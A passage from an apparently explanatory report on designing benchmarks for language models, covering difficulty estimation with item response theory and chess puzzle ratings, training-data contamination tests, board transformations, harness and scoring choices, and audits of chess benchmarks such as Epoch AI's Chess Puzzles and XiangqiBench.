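*SATURN* (2025) also argues that the solver's peak is hardly visible when people or language models reason step by step. It estimates difficulty from clause length and the numbers of variables and clauses. In tests of two models, this estimate explained 71% and 72% of the variation in how often at least one of three attempts succeeded. A builder can use a similar estimate to choose formula sizes, then check the estimate against the models' results.

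The 4.26 ratio also doesn't apply to structured formulas, such as those from Minesweeper boards or scheduling problems. Their clauses follow patterns that a solver can exploit, so modern solvers can solve many very large practical instances. Structure can also make a formula harder. For example, a formula can encode the claim that eleven pigeons occupy ten holes, with no two sharing. A person sees at once that this is impossible, but with the method most SAT solvers use, the length of the refutation grows exponentially with the number of pigeons.

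### How many provers fail

The TPTP library is a large collection of problems for automated theorem provers. Its *Problem and System Ratings* defines a problem's difficulty rating as the share of state-of-the-art provers that fail to solve it. A prover counts as state-of-the-art only if no other prover solves all the same problems and more, which keeps weak systems from raising the ratings.

For example, suppose prover A solves problems 1, 2 and 3, prover B solves 1 and 4, and prover C solves 1 and 2. A solves every problem that C solves, so only A and B count. Problem 1 is rated 0, or easy, because both solve it. Problem 2 is rated 0.5 because one of the two, B, fails to solve it. A problem that neither can solve is rated 1, or unsolved.

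According to TPTP's *Systems, Problems, and Ranking*, the provers' competition uses problems rated from 0.21 to 0.99, which excludes problems that nearly every prover can solve and those that none can. Someone who has already run several provers on goals from Lean or Isabelle can calculate the same rating from those results. The rating depends as much on the current provers as on the problem, so it falls as provers improve. A new benchmark should list which provers were used and when.

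### Item response theory

The same idea works with language models in place of provers. Item response theory uses a table of right and wrong answers to estimate the difficulty of each item and the ability of each model together. The two-parameter version, as given in *Measuring Competency, Not Performance* (2025), a study of medical benchmarks, is

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

- **θ** is the model's ability, usually on a scale where the average is 0 and the standard deviation is 1.
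- **b** is the item's difficulty, the ability at which a model has a 50% chance.
- **a** is the item's discrimination, which measures how sharply the chance of success rises with ability.

The table gives the chance of success on three items with the same difficulty, b = 1.

| Discrimination | Model with θ = 0 | Model with θ = 1 | Model with θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 2 | 12% | 50% | 88% |
| a = 0.5 | 38% | 50% | 62% |
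| a = −1 | 73% | 50% | 27% |

The item with a = 2 separates the models well, while the one with a = 0.5 gives little information about them. Weak models do better than strong ones on the last item, which often means something is wrong with the item.

The Elo formula is a special case of item response theory in which every item has the same discrimination. A Lichess puzzle's rating is therefore close to a difficulty estimate from that theory, with people as the test-takers.

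An item is most informative about models whose ability is close to its difficulty, as *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) points out. A builder who wants to compare the strongest models should therefore include many items that those models solve about half the time.

The main problem is that these methods come from exams with thousands of test-takers, but a benchmark may have results from only a few dozen models. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) measured how much this matters by splitting its models into two halves and fitting the formula to each. The 25 items with the highest discrimination in one half kept only 28% of that discrimination in the other half on one benchmark, and 38% on another. Adding prior assumptions that pull extreme estimates towards typical values raised these figures to 68% and 76%.

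Difficulty estimates can also be unstable when an item's discrimination is close to zero, because the curve is almost flat and may cross 50% far outside the range of the tested models' abilities. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) warns that one such item can dominate the average for a whole subject. *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset* (2026) reports estimated difficulties from −2.06 to 5.67 for part of the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam. An estimate of 5.67 probably means only that almost no model solved the item.

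If discrimination is positive, the formula also assumes that a model with higher ability is more likely to answer any given item correctly. *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) drops this assumption, because models can differ systematically in which items suit them.

### Selecting items that one model fails

A common way to make a test harder is to run a strong model on the candidate items and keep only those it gets wrong. This biases any comparison that includes that model.

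Suppose models A, B and C each solve 600 of 1,000 candidates, and the builder keeps the 400 that A failed. A scores zero on those 400. If B's mistakes are unrelated to A's, B still solves about 60%, or 240 items. C is a fine-tuned version of A and shares three-quarters of A's failures, so it solves only 100 items, or 25%. Three equally good models now appear to differ widely in ability. If A's answers vary between runs, it will get some of the 400 right on a second attempt, but the comparison will still be unfair.

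*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) found that in language-understanding tests, the ranking of models changed depending on which model filtered the examples. The filtered sets could also be unfairly hard for models built on the same pretrained model as the filter. *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021) adds that such filtering can entirely remove skills from a test if the filtering model already has them.

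It is safest to filter tasks with a solver that the benchmark won't rank. Pricope chose most of RetroChessBench's tasks after a GPT model had failed them, which biases the benchmark against GPT models. Epoch AI's generator avoids this bias because it selects positions that Stockfish failed to solve, and none of the language models tested is related to Stockfish.

### Do human ratings predict model results?

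On average, chess puzzles with higher ratings are harder for language models. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*, Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues (2026) tested nine models in October on 559 Lichess puzzles rated from 400 to 2800. They were studying how to improve prompts automatically, but they also checked whether the ratings reflected difficulty for the models. With the basic prompt, accuracy ranged from 5.8% for GPT-4o Mini to 55.4% for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

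They grouped the puzzles into 200-point bands and compared the average success rate with the rating.

| | Puzzles with one or two moves | Puzzles with three to five moves |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 400 to 1999 | 2000 to 2799 |
| Correlation between rating and success rate | −0.937 | −0.996 |
| Change in odds of success per 200 points | × 0.72 | × 0.45 |

Under the Elo formula, each 200-point increase in puzzle rating should multiply the odds of solving the puzzle by 0.32. A solver with a 50% chance would drop to 24%, but the observed factor of 0.72 gives 42%. Higher-rated puzzles were therefore harder for the models too, but by less than the formula predicts. Combining strong and weak models may explain part of the difference, because averaging their success curves produces a flatter one.

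The correlations are less impressive than they look because they are based on band averages, with eight bands in one case and four in the other, and averaging hides how much individual puzzles vary. A rating can be good for sorting puzzles into bands but still be a poor predictor of whether a model will solve a particular one.

The table also shows that difficulty is confounded with solution length. Every puzzle below 2000 has one or two moves, and every puzzle above it has three to five. A model must get every move right to earn credit, so longer solutions lower the score even if each move is no harder to find. If a model finds each move 80% of the time, it solves 64% of two-move puzzles but only 33% of five-move puzzles. When scores fall at 2000, we can't tell whether harder ideas or longer solutions caused the drop.

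Lesort and colleagues used almost the same mix of puzzle lengths in every band, so length doesn't explain the decline within each group. But length makes some of their other results hard to interpret. For example, Gemini 3.5 Flash solved about half the puzzles at a rating of 1980, which is almost exactly where the puzzles change from two moves to three.

The scoring rule determines how large this confound is. *ChessArena* (2025) also requires every move to be correct. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (2026) reports how often the complete line has no mistakes and how often the first move isn't a mistake, on 1,000 puzzles rated from 609 to 2905. Reporting both is better because the gap between them shows how much of the difficulty comes from length.

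### ChessQA's graded tasks

*ChessQA* (Wen, Tang and Anderson, 2025) scores only the first move of each puzzle and leaves out long solutions. Its 3,500 items fall into five categories, ordered from basic to abstract: the rules, common patterns, short tactics, judging which side is better, and choosing the right written comment on a move.

This order doesn't match difficulty. GPT-5 scored 97% on the rules and 40% on judging positions, but short tactics were hardest for the models as a group, with an average score of 17.4%. This is partly because judging a position means choosing from five evaluations, so guessing scores 20%, while a tactics puzzle has dozens of possible moves. Scores from different answer formats aren't comparable unless the builder adjusts for guessing.

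Wen and colleagues can increase difficulty by selecting puzzles with higher ratings, or by keeping the same position and making the answer choices harder to tell apart. For example, they can offer evaluations 100 centipawns apart instead of 200.

*Grounded Chess Reasoning in Language Models via Master Distillation* (Tang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gives results for ChessQA's tactics puzzles by rating level. The puzzles include 100 at each level and 500 others chosen by theme. The table shows percentages for four models from 2025.

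| Model | Up to 999 | 1000 to 1499 | 1500 to 1999 | 2000 and above | Theme puzzles | All 900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95 | 84 | 54 | 31 | 85.2 | 76.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88 | 86 | 70 | 44 | 78.2 | 75.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 32 | 29 | 15 | 11 | 28.6 | 25.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 11 | 10 | 14 | 16 | 16.0 | 14.6 |

For the first three models, accuracy falls steadily as the rating rises. DeepSeek-R1 shows no such pattern, perhaps because it solved so few puzzles at any level that a trend would be hard to distinguish from chance. Human ratings are therefore most useful for models that can already solve a reasonable proportion of the puzzles.

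GPT-5 is slightly ahead overall, but Gemini 3 Pro does better on the harder puzzles. If the test had used only the 400 puzzles chosen by rating, Gemini would have led by 72% to 66%. GPT-5's lead on theme puzzles and Gemini's lead on puzzles rated 1500 to 1999 are both larger than sampling error would usually produce. A single ability score can't describe this pattern, so a builder should publish results for each difficulty level as well as the total.

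### A procedure for setting difficulty

1. **Stratify the candidates.** Sort them by rating and solution length together, so that each rating band contains both short and long solutions. The Lichess file is large enough to fill most of the combinations missing from Lesort and colleagues' test. For positions without human ratings, use critical depth and whether the solution is a check or capture. Collect about twice as many candidates as the final test needs.

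2. **Run a pilot.** Give every candidate to 15 or more models that differ widely in strength and come from several developers. Use the same prompt and scoring rule as the final test. If possible, choose models that won't appear in the published ranking, and run each one several times to see how much its answers vary.

3. **Fit a simple model.** With so few test-takers, start with a version that gives every item the same discrimination. If the two-parameter version fits clearly better, use it with priors and repeat the split-half check. Then compare the estimated difficulties with the original strata. If items in a "hard" group turn out to be easy, look for a shortcut.

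4. **Check items that weak solvers pass and strong ones fail.** *Learning More from Less* (2026) uses a simple index for this: the success rate of the top 27% of models minus that of the bottom 27%. With 15 models, each group has four. If one of the strongest four and three of the weakest four solve an item, its index is 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5.

Such a result can occur by chance. If all eight models had a 50% chance of solving an item, the index would be −0.5 or lower about 14% of the time. The builder should test flagged items on more models and recheck the answer key, because strong models may be finding a better move than the one in the key. The builder should then discard any items that still favour weak solvers.

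5. **Hold harder items in reserve.** An item that no pilot model solves adds nothing to the current ranking but may be valuable a year later. Its key needs especially careful verification, since no model's success has supported it. When the best models solve about 90% of a band, replace some of its items with harder ones from the reserve. Keep some of the old items in the new version so that scores from the two versions can be put on the same scale.

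## Keeping items out of training data and testing for exposure

An item may also be easy for a model because it was in the model's training data. Developers of the leading models don't publish their training data, so a benchmark builder usually can't check for this directly. The builder can instead make exposure unlikely and look for signs of it in the scores.

### Four kinds of exposure

- **The position with its answer.** Anyone who trains a model on the Lichess puzzle file supplies both.
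- **The position without its answer.** A public game archive contains the position and the move someone played, which may be a mistake.
- **A near copy.** The training data contains the mirror image of the position, or the same position with an irrelevant pawn moved.
- **Practice on the same generator.** The model has trained on thousands of other items from the program that made the test.

No model has trained on a new position, but training data can still contain near copies of it. If the generator is public, as Epoch AI's is, a developer can also produce any number of practice items.

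Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, measured how much such training can raise scores. They further trained Olmo 3, a model with public training data, on half the items from each of three benchmarks, using either exact copies or rewritten versions that needed the same solution. They then tested it on both halves and on a related benchmark. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

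| Benchmark | Training items | Before | Trained half | Other half | Related benchmark, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR (reasoning about stories) | Exact copies | 66.0 | 87.9 | 87.3 | 28.3, 27.7 |
| MuSR | Rewritten | 66.0 | 85.8 | 86.2 | 28.3, 29.3 |
| MBPP (short programs) | Exact copies | 46.4 | 63.0 | 48.8 | 55.3, 49.2 |
| MBPP | Rewritten | 46.4 | 55.1 | 53.6 | 55.3, 67.0 |
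| ZebraLogic (logic grids) | Exact copies | 36.9 | 48.4 | 43.4 | 50.1, 49.5 |
| ZebraLogic | Paraphrased | 36.9 | 39.2 | 36.2 | 50.1, 49.3 |

On MuSR, the model gained about 20 points on items it had never trained on, but it did not improve on the related benchmark. Someone who tested it only on the unseen MuSR items could have mistaken the gain for a general improvement in reasoning.

The other results are less clear. Rewritten MBPP items also raised the score on the related benchmark by 12 points, which looks like useful learning. Paraphrased ZebraLogic items made almost no difference. The flat MuSR comparison is weak evidence because Olmo 3 scored close to chance on the related benchmark from the start.

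Scores also rose with less contamination. Spiesberger and colleagues estimate that about 4 in 10,000 of Olmo's training examples are near copies of any given MBPP item. They added near copies of MuSR items at that rate for each item, and three models then scored 10 to 11 points higher on unseen items than versions trained without the copies. Because they copied 125 items, 5% of the training set came from one benchmark, which is still a lot.

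Developers' usual filters look for matching text and miss most near copies. The best filter removed 6.5% of the near copies found for a set of programming-contest problems, and all the filters together removed 10.9%. A text filter would probably miss a mirrored chess position too. Converting every position to a standard form could catch it, but only someone with access to the training data could do that.

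None of these benchmarks uses game positions, but training on similar problems helps in chess too. For example, Tang's KinGPT, a 25-million-parameter model trained only on chess puzzles, beat recent open chess-trained language models on beginner-level puzzles.

### New games, random openings and private items

Lesort and colleagues can't rule out that models have already trained on their Lichess puzzles, so they supply scripts that build replacement sets from newer games. Each replacement set is protected only until the next models train on it.

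A new game can also repeat positions from older games. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker, 2026) simulated 50 games in which both sides chose among Stockfish's top three moves, and looked up every position in a database of 2.7 million master games. Most early positions were in the database, but the share found fell quickly and was lowest around move 30, when about 20 pieces were left on the board. A benchmark builder should therefore favour middlegame positions and check each one against older archives.

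A game that starts from a random opening, as in Epoch AI's generator, can still lead to familiar tactics. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a milder safeguard on a platform where language models play each other. The models kept choosing the Sicilian Defence, so the team added a version in which each game starts from one of 20 popular openings, with one move by each side already played. The ranking hardly changed, which suggests that the narrow choice of openings hadn't determined it. All 20 openings are common, so this version doesn't test play from unfamiliar positions.

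Whole games, as in *LLM CHESS*, avoid fixed positions altogether, but the builder gives up a certain answer key for each item.

Keeping the items private protects them better, but models still have to receive them to be tested. Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI* describes how the ARC Prize Foundation limits access to the games it makes for testing AI systems. Trusted partners, mostly large AI developers, can play 55 "semi-private" games over the internet, with a small risk that the games leak. The most closely guarded games run only on the foundation's servers, so competitors have to submit their code. A developer that won't hand over its model can't be tested that way. A builder who tests a commercial model through its usual interface sends every item to the developer and has to trust the developer not to train on them.

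For formal proofs, the builder can limit the benchmark to theorems added to a library after a model's training cutoff. A recent date is evidence only that the formal proof is new, and the mathematics may be much older. Lennart Carleson proved his theorem on paper in 1966, for example, so a model may know the argument even if every line of the Lean proof is new. Contributors also rename lemmas, generalise them and copy them from other proof assistants, so the builder should search older versions of the library for near copies of each goal.

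### Which transformations keep the answer

Transforming a known position is an easy way to change its text. The answer key has to change with the board, and some transformations also change the game value.

| Transformation | When it keeps the value | The move b1c3 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Flip top to bottom and swap the colours | Always | b8c6 |
| Mirror left to right | No castling rights | g1f3 |
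| Rotate by 180° and swap the colours | No castling rights | g8f6 |
| Rotate by 180° | No castling rights and no pawns | g8f6 |
| Rotate by 90° clockwise | No castling rights and no pawns | a7c6 |

A colour swap also has to change whose turn it is, exchange the two sides' castling rights and move any en passant square.

Mirroring a position left to right fails when castling is still possible, because it puts the kings on the d-file, where the rules don't allow castling. This matters even if castling isn't the answer, since the defender may need it in another line.

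Rotation fails with pawns because they move in only one direction. In the king-and-pawn example, a 180° rotation puts White's king on e3, White's pawn on d4 and Black's king on d1. Black's king is now behind the pawn and can't catch it, so all six of White's legal moves win, whereas only one won in the original position.

Other kinds of items can be altered in more ways without changing the answer. Rotating or reflecting the board doesn't change the answer to a Go life-and-death problem. Renaming the variables in a SAT formula or reordering its clauses doesn't change whether it has a solution.

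In 2025, Hu and colleagues tested whether six language models gave similar evaluations to equivalent positions, using rotated and mirrored boards. Five of the models answered without reasoning, while Gemini 2.5 Flash reasoned by default. The researchers counted a pair as consistent if the two evaluations differed by at most 300 centipawns.

GPT-5.1 was consistent on 97% of pairs when the only change was from FEN to a written description, 73% when the board was mirrored, and 3% when it was rotated by 180°. No model was consistent on more than 10.6% of the rotated pairs. In 818 answers about rotated boards, a model called a legal position illegal, claiming that one side had more than one king.

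These failures probably reflect trouble reading the board, not memorised answers, since the positions came from random play. The rotated positions were also unusual in other ways, because Hu and colleagues had removed all the pawns and White's king usually ended up on one of the two ranks furthest from its normal place. A low score on transformed items is therefore not enough to show that a model memorised the originals.

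Some of the pairs weren't exactly equivalent either, because castling rights were lost in 349 of the 500 mirrored pairs and 223 of the 500 rotated ones. The researchers used a shallow Stockfish search to confirm that the evaluations still roughly matched. A builder can avoid this by choosing positions where neither side can castle.

### Changing the rules

New rules make earlier practice less useful. *HardcoreLogic* (Liang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) presents 5,250 puzzles made by altering ten games, including Sudoku and Minesweeper. The changes include enlarging puzzles, removing clues, tightening or loosening constraints, replacing digits with letters, adding rules, and making puzzles unsolvable. Every model tested, including GPT-5, scored lower on these puzzles than on the originals.

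Accuracy fell on the changed puzzles mainly because they were harder. Liang and colleagues estimated that larger puzzles or fewer clues lowered open-weight models' accuracy by 25 to 74 percentage points in the six games where the team tried this. Changed rules lowered it by 30 points in Minesweeper, 14 in Sudoku, 6 in a route-finding puzzle and 4 in Skyscraper, a grid puzzle about building heights. Most of the new rules also required more work from a solver, so the results for changed rules don't separate the effect of unfamiliarity from that of difficulty.

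The exception is Minesweeper, where the new rule makes each number count clusters of touching mines instead of single mines. The altered puzzles had extra clues to keep the solution unique, so the solver made fewer decisions than before, yet the models did much worse. This is the study's best evidence that unfamiliarity with the rules itself hurts the models' performance. It isn't conclusive, because working out which mines touch may be hard for a language model even when a solver needs few decisions.

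The original scores may also have been too high. Eight of the ten games came from Enigmata, a published collection, and a ninth from ZebraLogic. Spiesberger and colleagues found at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic's test items word for word in Olmo 3's training data. If other models had also trained on the original puzzles, part of the drop comes from that exposure.

Changing a game's rules to guard against training-data exposure is most practical for puzzles that a SAT solver can solve again, because standard chess engines and tablebases no longer apply under the new rules. The model also has to learn those rules from the prompt, so the score partly measures how well it follows instructions.

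### Keeping the game secret

Epoch AI's *Mystery Game Puzzles* (July 2026) hides which game it uses. Its 100 positions come from a puzzle-oriented variant of a well-known game. Epoch AI makes and scores the items much as it does those in *Chess Puzzles*, using mid-game positions with a single best move.

Epoch AI keeps the game secret to discourage developers from training specifically for this test. Secrecy is the only defence here that directly targets practice on the same generator, because nobody can copy the generator without knowing the game. But a developer whose model takes the test could still find the positions in its own logs, and models may also have had plenty of practice on the well-known game the variant is based on.

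To protect the secret, Epoch AI has published no prompt, example positions or model transcripts. Outside readers therefore can't check:

- whether the answers are right, or whether they come from an exact solver or an engine;
- how many legal moves a typical position has, and so how often a guess succeeds;
- whether a wrong answer reflects poor reasoning or an unclear explanation of the rules;
- how closely the variant resembles games that models already know.

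The open *Chess Puzzles* benchmark shows the value of such checks. Its prompt, two example positions and generator are public, and five human players have tried samples of it. In October 2026 an outside organisation, Generality Labs, audited it and pointed out scoring problems. Epoch AI fixed the major ones in a new version. An auditor could also review the secret game under a confidentiality agreement. Epoch AI could also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the items now and release the items when it retires the test, so readers could confirm they hadn't changed.

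For now, a high score on *Chess Puzzles* and a low score on *Mystery Game Puzzles* would be reason to suspect chess-specific practice but wouldn't prove it, because outsiders can't tell whether the two tests are equally hard.

### Comparing familiar and unfamiliar positions

Pleiss and colleagues tried to measure the effect of familiarity directly. They prepared three sets of 500 chess positions:

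- **Familiar positions** are openings that each occur at least 1,000 times in the database of master games.
- **Randomly reached positions** come from playing ten random legal moves for each side. The researchers discarded any that appeared in the database.
- **Randomly assembled positions** have both kings and up to ten other pieces per side on random squares. They are valid positions, but most would never arise in a real game.

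Each model received a FEN string and had to give the best move. Stockfish measured the centipawn loss, which is how much worse the move made the position. The researchers capped the loss at 1,000 and scored illegal moves as 1,000. The table gives the average loss, with the share of illegal moves in brackets.

| Model and reasoning setting | Familiar | Randomly reached | Randomly assembled |
|---|---|---|---|
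| GPT-5, minimal | 56 (3.0%) | 441 (21.0%) | 838 (65.0%) |
| GPT-5, moderate | 9 (0%) | 70 (0%) | 287 (12.4%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash, lowest setting | 14 (0.2%) | 207 (8.2%) | 729 (51.6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6, extended thinking off | 35 (2.2%) | 434 (17.0%) | 830 (72.0%) |

The GPT-5 figures come from a shallower Stockfish search and a different move notation than the others, so small differences between models don't mean much. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all released stronger models since, and Pleiss and colleagues didn't test Gemini or Claude with more reasoning.

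All the models did worse as the positions became less familiar. But Pleiss and colleagues warn that unfamiliar positions may also be harder, and that their design can't separate the two effects. The chess engine Leela also did worse, though by a smaller margin, with an average loss of 4 centipawns on its best set and 54 on its worst. Its results don't separate the two effects either, because Leela learned from games against itself that started from the normal position.

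Weak moves also lose relatively little in the familiar set. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning lost about 26 centipawns on average when it played a legal move, and a random legal move lost only about four times as much. A model can therefore do well in these openings without having memorised the best moves.

Pleiss and colleagues put more weight on the illegal moves, because the rules are the same in every position. This is reasonable, but the sets also differ in how often the side to move is in check, which is 54% of the time in the randomly assembled positions, 0.4% in the familiar ones and 3.4% in the randomly reached ones. A player in check has few legal moves and has to notice the check first. With moderate reasoning, GPT-5 gave illegal moves in 21.9% of the assembled positions where it was in check and 0.9% of those where it was not.

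Check explains only part of the difference between the sets. Among positions without check, the older GPT-4o's rate of illegal moves still rose from 33% in the randomly reached set to 52% in the assembled set. A limit of 1,024 output tokens (short pieces of text) also affected Claude's result, cutting off 200 of its 500 answers in the assembled set. Excluding those answers lowers its rate of illegal moves from 72% to 54%.

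Models with little or no reasoning handle unusual boards badly, even when they only have to make a legal move. Reasoning cut GPT-5's average loss by 77% on familiar positions, 85% on randomly reached ones and 65% on assembled ones. Pleiss and colleagues suggest that reasoning mainly helps models use what they have memorised, since each additional token brought a smaller relative gain on less familiar positions. But the largest overall reduction came in the randomly reached positions, which models are unlikely to have memorised, and GPT-5 made no illegal moves there. These results fit better with the view that reasoning also helps models calculate.

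A fairer comparison would use rare positions that can arise in real play and match them to common ones by material and number of legal moves. Pleiss and colleagues propose this as future work. The two sets should also have the same share of positions in check.

### Testing an item set for exposure

A builder can look for memorised items by measuring how much accuracy drops when the colours are swapped in public items, and comparing that with the drop for new items. The drop for new items estimates how much harder it is to read a colour-swapped board.

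Suppose a model solves 60% of the public items but 48% of their colour-swapped versions. On new items of similar difficulty, it solves 50% of the originals and 47% of the swapped versions. The drops are 12 and 3 points, so about 9 points of the first drop may come from exposure to the public items. If the swap changes a quarter of the answers from right to wrong or from wrong to right, the 9-point difference would be hard to explain by chance with 500 items in each set, but could easily be noise with 100.

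This test detects only knowledge tied to the original text, so a model that has practised on the generator's items may do equally well on both versions. To detect such practice, Spiesberger and colleagues recommend also reporting results on a related benchmark on which the model scores well above chance. For a set of chess tactics, that could be a set of similar difficulty from a different generator. If a new model gains 20 points on the public generator's items but only 3 on the other set, practice on the public generator is a likely explanation.

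## Giving the test and scoring the answers

The same model can get very different scores on the same items depending on the harness, the software that connects the model to the test. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that on ARC-AGI-3, which tests AI systems on unfamiliar games, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the test maker's harness and 99.9% with OpenAI's. A benchmark builder therefore has to set the test conditions as carefully as the items and publish them with the scores.

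### What the model receives

Epoch AI presents each position in *Chess Puzzles* as a FEN string, not a picture. A picture would also test whether the model can recognise the pieces, so wrong answers would be harder to interpret. A model can misread FEN too, because it has to work out from the digits which square each piece occupies. One remedy is to add a list of the pieces and their squares. Chai, Peng and Xiong (2026) do this in XiangqiBench, a Chinese chess test described in *Finding the Move Is Not Winning the Game*, and tell the model to trust the list over the board diagram.

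Listing the legal moves in the prompt can help prevent illegal ones. *ChessArena* gave this list to most of the models it tested in 2025, which couldn't play effectively without it. Several still made many illegal moves. Epoch AI's prompt has no such list, so its scores also depend on whether a model knows how the pieces move. Either choice is reasonable, but scores obtained with a list aren't comparable with scores obtained without one.

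Letting a model run code matters more, because it may then be able to run a chess engine. Stockfish produced the answer keys for *Chess Puzzles*, so a model with access to Stockfish could reproduce nearly all of them. Epoch AI gives the model only a tool for submitting its answer.

An engine can also be part of the model. Queen, a Princeton language model, contains a board-reading network taken from the engine Leela. According to Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026), Queen is rated 2697, but without the network its language model is rated 514 and lost all 32 of its games. A ranking of general-purpose models should list such systems separately.

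### Token budgets and missing answers

Epoch AI allows 1,000,000 output tokens per puzzle. *ChessArena* allowed reasoning models 16,384 tokens and other models 4,096. Most current models can produce up to about 128,000 tokens in one response, so a model may need several responses to use Epoch AI's full budget.

How the builder treats unfinished answers can change a score by more than the sampling error. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 puzzles right and 25 wrong, and runs out of tokens on the other 15. Counting those 15 as wrong gives 60%, and dropping them gives 71%. If the builder instead forces a quick answer to each and 3 are right, the score is 63%. Dropping them is the worst option, because a model probably runs out of tokens on the harder puzzles.

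Server failures may have nothing to do with the puzzle. Chai and colleagues exclude trials that end in server errors, whereas *Pencil Puzzle Bench* counts failed requests as unsolved. Repeating the request is better than either, unless it failed because the model exceeded a time limit.

### The audit of Chess Puzzles

Generality Labs rated *Chess Puzzles* "Verified" in its October 2026 audit but also found several faults, which Epoch AI quotes in its response.

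| Fault in version 1 | Change in version 2 |
|---|---|
| A language model extracted and judged the answers, with a negligible number of extraction errors | The model submits its move through a tool, and a program checks for an exact match |
| Several Claude configurations often used up their token budgets without answering | The software asks a model to continue after a cut-off, and demands an immediate answer if the whole budget runs out |
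| Token budgets and judge models varied within a single version, and Epoch AI had not publicly documented the differences between versions | Epoch AI published the code and a changelog |

Epoch AI released version 2 on 14 October and retested every model it could. It describes the new scores as broadly similar to the old ones but not exactly comparable, and no longer shows the old scores. The second fault was probably the most serious, because it affected some models much more than others.

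When the token budget runs out, the model has to answer at its lowest reasoning effort. Epoch AI marks these forced answers in its records, so they can be counted separately. Content filters blocked 25 of the first 14,800 attempts under version 2. These failures wouldn't matter much if they were spread across many models, but if they all fell within one model's 100 puzzles, they could lower its score by up to 25 percentage points.

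The Stockfish version wasn't recorded and Version 2 can't fix that, but anyone with the items can still check the answer keys with a current version of Stockfish.

### Answer format and illegal moves

The scoring program for *Chess Puzzles* ignores differences in case, punctuation and spacing. The four-character answer format works unless a pawn promotes, when the usual computer notation adds a fifth letter for the new piece, as in e7e8q for a queen. An exact-match program would reject e7e8q if the key were e7e8, and a four-character key can't distinguish promotion to a queen from promotion to a knight. A builder should ask for the fifth letter or leave out positions where promotion is the answer.

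Benchmarks also treat illegal moves differently:

- In *Mystery Game Puzzles*, Epoch AI marks an illegal move as incorrect and records a response with no valid move as unanswered. Neither earns credit.
- *ChessArena*'s move-selection test assigns an illegal move a winning chance of zero, the same as a legal move that loses at once.
- chessbenchllm, a chess rating site for language models, allows one retry after an illegal move. A second illegal move loses the game.

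For single positions, Epoch AI's rule seems best, because a retry after an illegal answer gives one model a second chance that another model with a legal but wrong answer doesn't get. The builder should publish the numbers of wrong, illegal and missing answers separately, since they indicate different problems.

Testers should also record the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. *ChessArena* used 0.2. Epoch AI generally uses each developer's default and leaves the system prompt empty.

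### The human baseline and the model scores

Epoch AI asked five chess players to solve 20 randomly chosen puzzles each, working alone without an engine or AI. It excluded one of player D's puzzles because the player had accidentally seen the engine's solution. The last column gives an approximate 95% interval for each player's score, calculated from the number of correct answers.

| Player | Rating | Correct | Minutes per puzzle | 95% interval |
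|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2400 | 15 of 20 (75%) | 2.0 | 53–89% |
| B | 2035 | 15 of 20 (75%) | Not reported | 53–89% |
| C | 2265 | 10 of 20 (50%) | 3.2 | 30–70% |
| D | 1700 | 9 of 19 (47%) | 6.5 | 27–68% |
| E | 2000 (online) | 8 of 20 (40%) | 6.8 | 22–61% |

Player B scored higher than player C despite a rating 230 points lower, but the intervals are so wide that the difference could easily be due to chance. The baseline shows that the puzzles are hard for strong players who spend a few minutes on each, but it can't give a reliable figure for "human level".

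The best model score was below 40% at launch, but by July 2026 GPT-5.6 Sol led 55 models with 64.0%, according to The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026). That was a version 1 score, so it isn't directly comparable with version 2 results.

The human sample was also harder than the full set. Models scored an average of 5.4 percentage points lower on it. If GPT-5.6 Sol's score fell by the same amount, it would be about 59%, which is inside the interval for the two best players. These results therefore don't show whether the model was better or worse than those players.

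### Scoring one move, a line or a win

Epoch AI scores only the first move. *ChessArena* requires the whole solution of a Lichess puzzle. It shows the model the new position before each move and fails it if any move doesn't match the solution. A third method has the model play against an engine and scores only the result.

| What earns credit | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The first move | Cheap, and the builder has to verify only one move | A model can find the move without knowing how to continue |
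| The full line | Tests the continuation | Can reject other moves that also win |
| A win against a defender | Accepts any winning route | Needs many calls, and depends on how well the defender plays |

XiangqiBench, released in October 2026, makes it possible to compare the first and third methods on the same trials.

### XiangqiBench

Chai and colleagues took 119 composed endgames from classical books on Chinese chess, in all of which Red moves first and can force checkmate. They didn't trust the printed solutions, so they searched most positions with Pikafish, a Chinese chess engine derived from Stockfish, for 0.8 seconds each by default. When Pikafish couldn't confirm a position, they used a search limited to moves that give check. They also reviewed all 119 by hand. They don't describe the mates as formally proved, because the searches were limited and didn't produce complete proof trees.

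The model plays Red, and Pikafish defends as Black, searching to depth 18. The game can last up to 40 plies, although the longest recorded mate takes only 11. In 106 positions, Black would also have a forced mate if it were Black's turn, so one slow move by Red can lose the game.

Each of 12 models tried every position three times under two conditions, which makes 8,568 trials. In the "Sighted" condition, the model received the board and the legal moves after every turn. It could also test a sequence of moves on a copy of the board, but had to supply Black's replies itself. In the "Restricted" condition, it saw the board only at the start and then had to keep track of the position from the moves.

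In the Sighted trials, models played the engine's preferred first move 26.1% of the time. They won 13.9% of those trials (155 of 1,117), compared with 0.8% of the trials in which they played another legal first move.

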